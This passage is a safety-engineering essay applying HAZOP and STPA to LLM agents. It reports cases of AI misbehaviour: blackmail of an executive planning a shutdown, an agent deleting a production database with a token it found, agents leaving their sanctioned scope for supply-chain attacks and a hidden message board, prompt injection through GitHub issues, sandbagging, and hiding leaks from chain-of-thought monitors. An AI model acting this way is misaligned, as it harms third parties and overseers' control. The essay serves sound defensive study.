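In the third step, analysts ask whether each control action could be hazardous if the controller doesn't provide it, if the controller does provide it, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. The *STPA Handbook* describes these four categories as "provably complete", but analysts still have to think of the contexts. An unsafe control action has to include its context because the same action can be safe in one situation and hazardous in another. Braking, for example, is correct when an aircraft lands but dangerous during a normal takeoff. Analysts then invert the full statement into a constraint, such as a rule that the controller must not brake during a normal takeoff.

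Unlike HAZOP, STPA does not start from a design intent. Leveson and Thomas warn against describing hazards as deviations from specified functions, because the specification itself may be wrong. Their example is an aircraft flying into the ground under the crew's control, which an analysis of technical failures could omit. They also claim that tools built on their theory of accidents can include everything older methods such as HAZOP would find. Because this claim comes from the method's developers and rests on their theory, it is worth testing on a single interface.

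### `send_email` analysed both ways

In an STPA of the calendar agent, the model is a controller and `send_email` is one of its control actions. The calendar and the attendees' plans make up the controlled process, and tool results provide feedback. The HAZOP kept 14 rows for this interface, and 13 of them fit under the four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind | Example | HAZOP rows |
|---|---|---|
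| Not provided | The agent doesn't email Bob after the calendar accepts the move | 2 |
| Provided | The agent emails Bob the title of an appointment that he isn't attending | 8 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent emails Bob before the calendar accepts the new time | 3 |
| Wrong duration | Doesn't apply, since the agent sends each email in a single action | 0 |

The remaining row concerns an address that is missing or no longer works. STPA would cover this in its fourth step, as a control action that doesn't have its intended effect.

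For this interface, the two methods find much the same problems and lead to the same rules. HAZOP's guidewords help more with the text of the email. An empty message, one that leaks information, and one that swaps the old and new times all count as "provided" in STPA, but each has its own guideword in HAZOP. The *STPA Handbook* suggests checking for values that are excessive, insufficient or in the wrong direction, but these checks suit quantities such as braking force better than the text of an email.

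STPA does better than HAZOP when every part behaves as intended. Suppose Bob has a calendar agent too, and 3 pm clashes with something in his calendar. His agent moves the meeting back to noon, the user's agent moves it to 3 pm again, and both agents correctly notify everyone each time. No single email or update deviates from its intent. An STPA diagram would show two controllers acting on one meeting, and the *STPA Handbook* discusses the coordination problems this arrangement can cause. A HAZOP team could find the loop by applying the guideword "more" to the number of updates in a day, but only if it had thought of that parameter.

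STPA also has analysts check for missing feedback, which is on its list of reasons for an unsafe control action. While drawing the diagram, before applying any guideword, the HAZOP team noticed that the agent had no tool for reading Bob's replies. STPA's list also includes a controller's assumption that an earlier action succeeded, which could explain why the agent tells the user that Bob knows about the move when the email to him has bounced.

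HAZOP covers the model's inputs more directly, with separate rows for an instruction hidden in an event description and for a false memory. STPA reaches both only in the fourth step, if an analyst asks why the agent would send a harmful email. The boundary between feedback and control is also less clear for a language model. On the diagram, an event description is feedback about the calendar, but the model may obey a sentence in it as a command. According to the *STPA Handbook*, confusing control with feedback usually makes little difference, since a later step will find the same scenarios. For tool results, it would be safer to examine the same arrow as both feedback and control.

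Both methods take time. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied an adapted STPA to an assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50 and explored controls for three of those. The *STPA Handbook* recommends no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, but Hong and colleagues deliberately included minor losses and people whom the assistant affects only indirectly. Generating the hazards took minutes and cost less than $2, so deciding which ones mattered was probably more work. They found that the assistant might recommend trails in dangerous conditions or ecologically sensitive areas. A HAZOP team that defined the intent as "recommend trails that match the request" would have no reason to record this as a deviation.

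### An agent inside an AI company

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius analyses an agent that runs experiments for researchers at an AI company. The agent can read and change sensitive code and use web pages, and nobody knows whether to trust it. The case comes from an earlier sketch of a safety argument based on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. Mylius lists 14 people, teams and components, including monitors, a human auditor and the scaffold. He focuses on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and on one of 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

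He then develops loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions:

- The team responsible for the safeguards detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down, because managers want to finish urgent research.
- The scaffold resets the agent's memory, but a bug leaves some of it in place and nothing verifies the reset.
- The agent persuades the human auditor to classify a malicious solution as trustworthy.
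- The agent makes small changes to files that it is allowed to edit, and uses them to carry information past a memory reset.

The first scenario is hard to find with a HAZOP of the scaffold, because the pressure on the team doesn't pass through any interface of the model. The second would fit a HAZOP well, since an incomplete reset is a "part of" deviation. In the fourth, the file changes pass through an ordinary tool call, but a HAZOP team would need to think of their content as storage for the agent.

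Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. He concedes that other systematic methods could find the same ones, so his analysis doesn't show that STPA is better than HAZOP. No second team analysed the same system for comparison, and the earlier safety argument wasn't meant to be exhaustive. He acknowledges that critics may object to STPA's subjectivity and cost. On the second point, he cites a Google study of service reliability in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He recommends a trial of STPA on a real system with information from its developers.

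### An STPA of an STPA tool

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to their own software, which uses language models to draft hazard analyses. The controllers in their diagram include the model, the software that validates its work, a component that compares the answers of several models, an export gate and an engineer. The hazards they found include:

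- The tool calls a model without logging the call.
- The model's version changes between runs without anyone noticing.
- The tool emails a report that still has validation errors.
- Someone tampers with the description of a system and so steers its analysis.
- The comparison reports total disagreement because the models gave different names to the same items.

Most of these are faults in the scaffold. Tetteh and colleagues turned them into rules and linked each rule to a place in the code. For example, the software blocks the PDF and the email until there are no validation errors or an engineer records a reason for the exception. Tetteh and colleagues have built enforcement similar to what Doshi and colleagues only propose.

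Other problems start in the model, such as inventing a safety standard. The tool checks cited standards against a reference list, which doesn't require knowing why the model invents them. Adding 21 written principles to the prompt also helped, raising the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80% in a test with 20 adversarial requests. The other 20% were still not fully safe, which is a reason to keep checks outside the model.

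The study also shows that an STPA is complete only for the control structure it is based on, much as a HAZOP is complete only for its diagram. For every control action, the tool creates four slots, and the model has to fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Yet when different models analysed the tool itself under identical settings, GPT-4o produced 48 entries and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. At four slots per action, these figures correspond to 12 and 62 control actions, because the models had drawn different control structures. No safety engineers analysed the same system independently, so the longer list may contain more real hazards or just more detail.

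### Why the controller acts unsafely

In an ordinary control system, engineers write the process model and can inspect it. In an aircraft example from the *STPA Handbook*, the wheel speed signal may briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working. The brake controller then registers the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. An engineer can find the stored value for "stopped", see what sets it, and require more evidence before it changes.

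For the email that mentions the medical appointment, STPA suggests similar explanations. The control algorithm may be flawed, if the model habitually gives reasons, or the process model may be wrong, if the model treats Bob as a relative who already knows. Both were among the four possible causes behind "model error" in the HAZOP worksheet. STPA helps the analyst sort those causes better than a blank column does, but it provides no stored value to inspect. Researchers may find something comparable to one inside the network (see *Dividing the model itself into nodes*).

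STPA therefore moves the problem of the opaque model into the fourth step, which can be difficult even without a language model. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

Moving the problem does have benefits. In STPA, analysts derive constraints in the third step, before anyone explains the controller's behaviour, so the constraints don't depend on that explanation. Analysts also assume the worst case and keep an unsafe control action on the list even if it seems unlikely or a safeguard already exists. This makes them less likely to drop a rare fault just because nobody saw it in testing. Many of the questions in the fourth step concern missing feedback, bad data or commands that don't take effect, and analysts can investigate these problems in the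 scaffold.

Mylius lists three causes for his scenario about hidden files: a code review that misses patterns of small changes, permissions that are too broad, and designers who assumed that the agent would use files only for its task. All three lie outside the agent, and each suggests a remedy, but they don't explain why the agent would want to keep information after a reset or how likely it is to try.

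STPA helps less where no simple check exists. "The agent moves Bob's meeting to 3 pm when he has just come off an overnight flight" is a valid unsafe control action, and inverting it gives a rule about flights. The next bad meeting time will have a different context and need another rule, so the analysts face the same difficulty as the HAZOP team that tried to write an intent for a good meeting time.

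A team already planning a HAZOP of an agent would probably benefit most from borrowing STPA's first two steps. Listing losses before writing the design intents could reveal an intent that is itself harmful. Drawing the other controllers, including users, other people's agents and whoever chooses the model version, would bring hazards that start outside the scaffold into the analysis. The team could then apply the HAZOP guidewords at each interface, where they give more specific prompts than STPA's four categories.

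## Checking the worksheet against recorded agent failures

The calendar agent is invented, and so are most of the failures in its worksheet. Other agents have failed in real use or in experiments, and people have published what happened. A team can test the method on each case with four questions:

1. Was the interface on the diagram?
2. Which guideword fits the deviation?
3. Could a team have written the row beforehand?
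4. Would the cause column have helped anyone choose a safeguard?

The most informative cases are experiments in which researchers kept the scaffold fixed and changed only the model. The worksheet would be the same for each model, so it can't explain any difference in behaviour.

### Failures on lines that a team would draw

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak through GitHub's official connector, which lets an agent work with code repositories (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). An attacker posts an issue, normally a bug report, in a public repository and puts instructions for an agent in it. When the repository's owner asks an agent to look through the open issues, the agent reads the planted one, collects information from the owner's private repositories and publishes it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read.

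A diagram drawn from the code would show every interface in this attack. The guideword "as well as", applied to content, fits both the issue and the pull request. The calendar agent's worksheet has equivalent rows for the invitation that contains an instruction and the email that mentions a medical appointment. The cause column would also have been useful, because "an outsider writes instructions into an issue" leads to a rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as the limit of one repository per session that Invariant Labs suggests.

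The Cursor agent that deleted a company's production database also acted through an ordinary line, its tool for running commands. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential error during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. PocketOS later recovered the data, from an internal snapshot according to Chen and colleagues.

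"Deletes production data" would have been one of the first rows in a HAZOP of this agent, under "other than" on destination. The team would probably have gone wrong in the safeguards column, where it could have listed a token thought to be limited to domain settings, the backups, and the written safety rules that, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS had given the agent. The row would have looked well covered, but none of those safeguards worked. Trying to delete an empty volume with the token would have exposed the token's real permissions, and a practice recovery would have shown where the backups were.

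Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, where developers test changes, and hadn't checked. Based on that answer, the cause column would list the agent's mistaken belief. However, the model wrote the explanation after the deletion, and it isn't a record of how the model chose the call.

### A message channel that nobody planned

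In July 2026, agents from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

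The design intent was to isolate the agents, so an engineer would have drawn them with no line between them. To find the channel, the team would have had to ask where one agent could leave something that another could read, which is a question about the whole diagram rather than any one node. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes a similar scenario in its STPA of an AI company's agent, in which the agent carries information past a memory reset in ordinary files.

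The cause column would probably have been wrong too. A team that expected cheating would most likely have listed stealing the answers as the motive and recommended keeping the answer key out of reach. According to METR, the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys, so protecting the key would not have addressed the main motive.

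### Memories that are nearly true

One row in the calendar agent's worksheet concerns a false note that later runs read back correctly. *MemEvoBench* measures this kind of failure. In 108 of its cases, an agent answers questions about subjects such as health, finance and privacy using a mix of correct and misleading memories. The misleading ones are mostly accurate but omit a caveat or stretch a conclusion. For example, a memory that coffee relieved somebody's migraine may lead the agent to recommend coffee without enough medical caution.

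The guideword "part of" fits a missing caveat. The guideword "more", applied to amount, fits another pattern in the benchmark, in which several entries repeat the same bad advice and the agent treats their agreement as evidence. Checking entries one at a time would miss the repetition. A team could have written both worksheet rows beforehand, because the memory read is on the diagram.

The researchers gave nine models the same questions and initial memories. In the first round, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers in 49% of cases and GPT-4o in 89%. Much newer models are available, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the models differed even though they received identical text at every inward interface.

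The researchers also removed the memories for some of the models, which tests whether "misleading memory" belongs in the cause column. In another 83 "workflow cases", the agent has to complete tasks with tools.

| Model | Type of case | Unsafe with memory | Unsafe without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Questions | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | Questions | 85% | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Questions | 84% | 43% |
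| Qwen3-32B | Workflow | 77% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Workflow | 78% | 77% |

Memory accounts for a large part of the failures on the questions, but removing it made almost no difference in the first round of the workflow cases, possibly because the tool results there can themselves contain private details or planted instructions. A team that had written "misleading memory" in both rows would have cleaned the memory and found its tool-using agent about as unsafe as before.

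How well a safeguard works also depends on the model. Giving the question-answering agents tools for correcting memories and searching the web reduced unsafe answers from 49% to 16% for GPT-5, but only from 85% to 66% for Qwen3-32B. The same entry in the safeguards column would therefore represent much more protection with GPT-5 than with Qwen3-32B.

Agents can also become less safe over several runs, which a single run would not show. In some tests, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, and the scaffold stored this feedback for the next round. Averaged over the nine models, the share of answers to the questions that were unsafe rose from 76% in the first round to 86% in the third. Without the feedback, it stayed at about 75%. To look for this change, a team would need the guideword "drift" or a worksheet row that covers several runs together.

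### Blackmail through an ordinary email tool

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

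The interface is `send_email`, and the guide word "other than", applied to the email's content, covers a threat. A team might have written a row for an abusive email, but would have needed some knowledge of misalignment research to write one for blackmail. The calendar agent's privacy rule wouldn't have helped much, because the executive already knows about his own affair and the threat, which is the harmful part of the email, carries no label.

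Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that the prompts put important facts unusually close together and left the model few other options, and that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The 96% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a working email agent would blackmail anyone, but it is evidence that a failure can deserve a row on the worksheet before anything like it has happened in deployment.

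### One worksheet for eight models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has made the best comparison with a fixed scaffold. It followed an incident in July 2026, when agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations outside the test. OpenAI counts 19 events, two of which involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack* through software belonging to someone who had no part in the test. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target may use.

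Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of situation in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The agent had to solve a hard security challenge on listed networks. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote the results of the agent's tool calls, so the agent's actions could not reach a real system.

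A HAZOP diagram of this agent would be small. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's task, a summary of earlier work and the tool results. It can run a command, submit an answer or write to the user. For the command tool, the guide word "other than", applied to the destination parameter, covers any command that affects a system outside the listed networks. An obvious safeguard is a network filter that allows only the listed addresses.

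According to Help Net Security, the pre-release GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage of the attack, an attempt to deliver malicious code, in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Souly and colleagues tested both models on the same 100 scenarios, with the same simulator and a limit of 200 turns, and ran each scenario five times. They switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Everything a worksheet would record about the set-up was the same for both models, so one worksheet would describe both agents, even though the hazard was 4.6 times as frequent with Astra.

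Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, extended the comparison to eight models on the same 100 scenarios. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why those that didn't complete the attack had stopped.

| Model | Runs that reached the final stage | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
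| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate fell from 60% of runs to 0.3%. A team that rates likelihood from 1 to 5 could give this row the top score before the update and drop it afterwards.

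The two zeros also need to be interpreted differently, because Opus 5.5's stated reason for stopping was mostly scope or harm, whereas GPT-5.5's was mostly that the attack was impractical. GPT-5.5's zero would therefore be less reliable if a later change to the environment made the attack easier. As with the rarely leaked appointment, runs without a failure don't rule out a low failure rate, and repeated runs of 100 scenarios give less assurance than the same number of runs on different scenarios would.

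How often a model attacks matters even if the team chooses the same safeguard for every model. Suppose a company will accept one delivered attack per 1,000 runs, and each attacking run tests the network filter once. At the rates in the table, the filter can fail at most once in 70 tests with Sol, once in 320 with Astra and once in 600 with Mythos 5. The worksheet would have led the team to the filter, but they would need test runs with each model to know how reliable it must be.

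### What could explain the gap

The models started from the same text, but their runs diverged because the simulator wrote tool results in response to each model's commands and sometimes went back to correct a mistake. Some settings also differed in the wider comparison. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, and its 8% might have been higher with more context.

A larger difficulty is that some models noticed the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, against 24% for Sol. Astra may have attacked more often because it thought nobody would get hurt. Souly and colleagues can't rule this out, but they observe that Astra sometimes attacked a target after describing it as probably real. Astra also reported flaws in the simulation that didn't exist. For example, it counted 63 characters in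 a string that had 64.

For Anthropic's newer models, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as people intend) in only 2% of runs. The later models, which attacked far less, raised this possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall from 60% reflects better behaviour and how much better recognition of tests.

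These doubts affect what the rates mean for deployment. They are a weaker defense of the worksheet, because a model's recognition that it is in a simulation also happens inside the model. Whichever explanation is right, the frequency changed while the diagram, the intents and the rows stayed the same.

The ranking of models doesn't carry over to other work either. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73 across 54,218 tasks, or roughly 6 and 13 per 10,000. OpenAI is reporting on its own models, and its flags cover more than supply-chain attacks, so the two results can both be right. A team therefore can't copy the model node's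 likelihood from one agent's worksheet to another's.

### What a change to the scaffold achieved

AISI also kept the model fixed and changed the text at an interface. The original task named the networks that were in scope and some systems that were out of scope, but didn't mention the public internet. Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early tests, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

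A HAZOP could well have led a team to that sentence, because applying the guideword "part of" to the content of the user message prompts the team to ask what the task description leaves out. The effect was about as large as the difference between Astra and Sol, so the worksheet would have been useful. But the remaining 8% came from runs in which the instruction was clear, and the team would need a safeguard outside the model for those.

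A worksheet row for the user's reply, another interface, would also have helped. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The scaffold always replied with the same automatic instruction to continue using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. The deviation is "other than" applied to the reply's source, since a script answers where a person should. Applying Guiochet's attribute for the condition on a message would also have identified it.

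Souly and colleagues found that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. The faulty approval was in the scaffold for all three models, but only Astra used it. A team that had recorded only Sol and GPT-5.5 runs would have had no evidence about this part of the scaffold and no particular reason to examine it before switching to Astra.

### Correcting what the model reads

In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. A HAZOP team reading those transcripts would probably have written "wrong belief" in the cause column and recommended giving the model better information. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this remedy in an experiment.

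When a long run fills the context, the scaffold has the model summarise its work, then continues the run from that summary. The summary is a form of memory, so it leaves the model through one interface and returns through another. The original summary contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the software's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and resumed the run in a simulation just before Mythos 5 was due to submit its malicious code.

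After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Here the team would have found and corrected a real deviation at the memory interface, but the hazard would have remained. An explicit instruction had much more effect than the facts. This counts against a simple wrong belief as the cause, although a model's answer to a question may not show what information it used while working. The gap between answer and behaviour also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was still clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but small or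 absent for Sol, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers also keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they had no detailed information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

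That explanation would change the safeguards column. A team might have listed a second model that reads the agent's reasoning and raises an alarm. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the faulty reasoning made the actions look acceptable. A monitor that relies on the agent's justification can miss an attack when the same fault produces both. A network filter doesn't have this weakness, because it checks only the destination.

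Some causes were in the scaffold. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI said its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. Misconfigurations had sometimes led agents to conclude that the task could not be solved within its scope. A HAZOP team could have found and fixed these problems without a theory of how the model works.

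### The cases together, and the problem of hindsight

| Case | On the diagram? | Guideword | Row beforehand? | Useful cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub connector leak | Yes | "As well as" on content | Yes | Yes, an outsider's instructions |
| PocketOS deletion | Yes, but with the wrong permissions noted | "Other than" on destination | Yes, probably with safeguards that didn't work | Partly; the model's own explanation is weak evidence |
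| Hugging Face message board | Probably not | None until someone draws the channel | Unlikely | Probably not; the obvious motive was the wrong one |
| Misleading memories | Yes | "Part of" on content, "more" on amount | Yes | Yes for questions, hardly for workflow cases |
| Blackmail experiment | Yes | "Other than" on content | Only with specialist knowledge | Little |
| AISI's attack simulations | Yes | "Other than" on destination | Yes in outline, but not its severity | Partly; scope and approval, but not the differences between models |

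This table makes the method look better than it is, because anyone who fills it in already knows what happened, and "other than" can describe almost any failure after the event. The AISI entry is an example. A row about commands that reach the wrong system is easy to write, and on 21 July 2026 AISI had reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cyber evaluations, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) notes. Yet AISI said it hadn't anticipated the extent and severity of the behaviour in its own incident. A team writing in June might have imagined an agent scanning a stranger's website. It would have had less reason to imagine one inventing several people to pressure a software maintainer, and might have rated the consequences as minor.

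The choice of cases has a similar effect. People publish failures they noticed, and they tend to notice a deleted database or a malicious code change sooner than a slightly worse meeting time. Failures that never look wrong at an interface are the hardest for a HAZOP to find and the least likely to appear in a table like this one.

A fairer test would choose a team that hadn't heard of the incident and give them the diagram and documents as they stood before it. The team would fill in the whole worksheet, including likelihoods and safeguards, before anyone told them what the agent did. The score should count the rows matching the incident that the team would have acted on. It should also count how many other rows the team rated just as highly, because a team could avoid missing any incident by marking all 126 rows as urgent.

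## Dividing the model itself into nodes

So far the model has been a single node, and "model error" has stood in the cause column for anything that went wrong inside it. If a team could divide the model, it would have smaller parts to examine and more specific causes to record. A useful part has to pass three tests:

1. *Boundary*: the team can tell what enters the part and what leaves it.
2. *Intent*: somebody has stated what the part should do.
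3. *Passage*: the relevant information has to go through the part.

A fuel line passes all three tests. It has a steel wall, its purpose is on the drawing, and fuel can reach the receiving tank only through it. The passage test applies the principle of complete mediation on a smaller scale.

Engineers could look for nodes in the model's layers, in its written reasoning, or in structures that researchers have found inside it. They could also replace one broad model call with several narrow ones.

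### HILLS and its layers

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies HAZOP to the inside of a learned component. Its method, HILLS, has three levels. The system level covers users, hardware and data transmission. The lifecycle level covers the steps in building the model, such as collecting and labelling data. The inner level covers the model's structure.

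The example is an underwater robot that finds and enters a dock. YOLO, an object detector, estimates the dock's position from camera images, and the robot uses that estimate to plan its path. At the system level, the row for "no action" describes the robot receiving no camera data and drifting in the current. One remedy is to add acoustic guidance as a second way of sensing. At the lifecycle level, "wrong label" covers human errors in labeling training images, which make the detector less accurate.

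At the inner level, each layer is a node if the model has up to five layers. In larger models, a node is a functional block of several layers. The team used blocks for YOLO, including one for extracting features from the image and one for detecting objects. HILLS adds five guidewords for its two lower levels: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (some data can't be labelled). These are some of the rows for feature extraction, lightly reworded:

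| Deviation | Latent hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise extraction | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Use a deeper network |
| Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable kernel size (how much of the image a layer examines at once) | Match the kernel size to the dataset |
| Wrong extraction | Some units stop responding | Learning rate too high during training | Choose a suitable learning rate |
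| Wrong extraction | Lost image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the data | Check whether the network needs pooling, and which type |

Every cause in these rows is a setting that an engineer chose, so the table is a reasonable checklist for designing a small vision network, but it doesn't describe anything that training put into the weights. "Wrong extraction" also has no stated intent to compare against, so the team infers the deviation from a wrong output. Qi and colleagues suggest explanation methods that can locate the layer contributing most to an error.

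A large language model fits this scheme badly. YOLO at least has blocks with different jobs, whereas a language model is mostly a stack of layers built to the same design. Its layers also fail the passage test. They share a running set of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer reads the stream and adds its own result:

h₍ₗ₊₁₎ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream before layer l, and fₗ is what the layer computes from it. The formula also carries hₗ forward unchanged, so information from earlier layers can reach later ones without layer l processing it. The team could instead make the whole stream between two layers its node. Everything would then pass through the node, including whatever the model has worked out on every subject, so the node's intent would be no more specific than the whole model's.

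The levels in HILLS were hard to connect. Its rules for linking deviations at different levels work best if the analysts happened to use the same guideword for both. The alternative was a network of probabilities, for which Qi and colleagues gave only illustrative numbers and called practical use an open challenge. They named STPA as future work, and a largely overlapping group took it up a year later. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that none had gone below the level of a whole component. The group's extension, DeepSTPA, keeps the layer-by-layer view and adds control loops for preparing data and training. They tried it on an automatic braking system and compared it with ordinary STPA mainly by the control structures, reasoning that more control actions may lead analysts to more hazards. A list of additional, independently confirmed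 hazards would be stronger evidence.

The lifecycle level carries over better, because labelling and data collection are designed activities with people responsible for them. A company that trains an agent could write an intent for how it grades practice runs, such as "reward only runs that stay within the user's permission", and apply the guide word "wrong" to the grades. This might find the kind of training fault that Järviniemi and colleagues suspected in Mythos 5.

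### Reasoning that the model writes before it acts

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they request a tool call. For the calendar agent, this text would lie between the event list and the decision to email Bob, so it looks like a line from planning to acting.

The boundary is clear because the reasoning is a separate stretch of text, but access to it may be limited. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, couldn't compare Astra's reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had no access to Sol's.

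The best evidence on what the text adds comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In its tests, an agent performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. The question may be about whether a planted hint influenced the answer, which steps the agent took, or a property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It scores high only if it catches the behaviour without raising many false alarms.

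Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions. OpenAI explains why with the example of *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately underperforms. A poor result looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or chose not to, but the reasoning may show which it was and so provide the information missing from the cause column.

In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with Astra's release, the company stated that Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI added that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the system card also reports lower scores in tests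 without any such instruction. The faults it found there match ordinary guidewords:

| Deviation in the reasoning | What OpenAI found | How a team could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| "No" on content | Astra's reasoning is empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's | Measure its length |
| "Part of" on content | Short reasoning often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs | Compare the reasoning with the actions |
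| "Other than" on content | A planted change shifts Astra's answers, but the reasoning gives an independent-looking rationale | Repeat the run with and without the change |

Most of the difference from Sol came from the first two rows, and much of it disappeared when the researchers compared reasoning of equal length. The difference in the third row persisted at longer lengths in two test sets, one on health questions and one on destructive actions. In the calendar agent, a stored note that Bob prefers afternoons might shift the model towards 3 pm while the reasoning describes 3 pm only as the first free slot, and a reader couldn't detect this from any single transcript.

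A better score can also be misleading. Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, partly because of a test in which both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. OpenAI concludes that Astra was worse at hiding the leak, not less inclined to hide it.

Monitorability differs from *faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. A monitor can catch misbehaviour from text that leaves out much of the computation, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the two as needing separate evidence. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. The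 paper lists three ways faithfulness can be low: the model justifies an answer after the fact, the text helps the computation without describing it, or the text carries a hidden code. OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden codes in Astra's reasoning.

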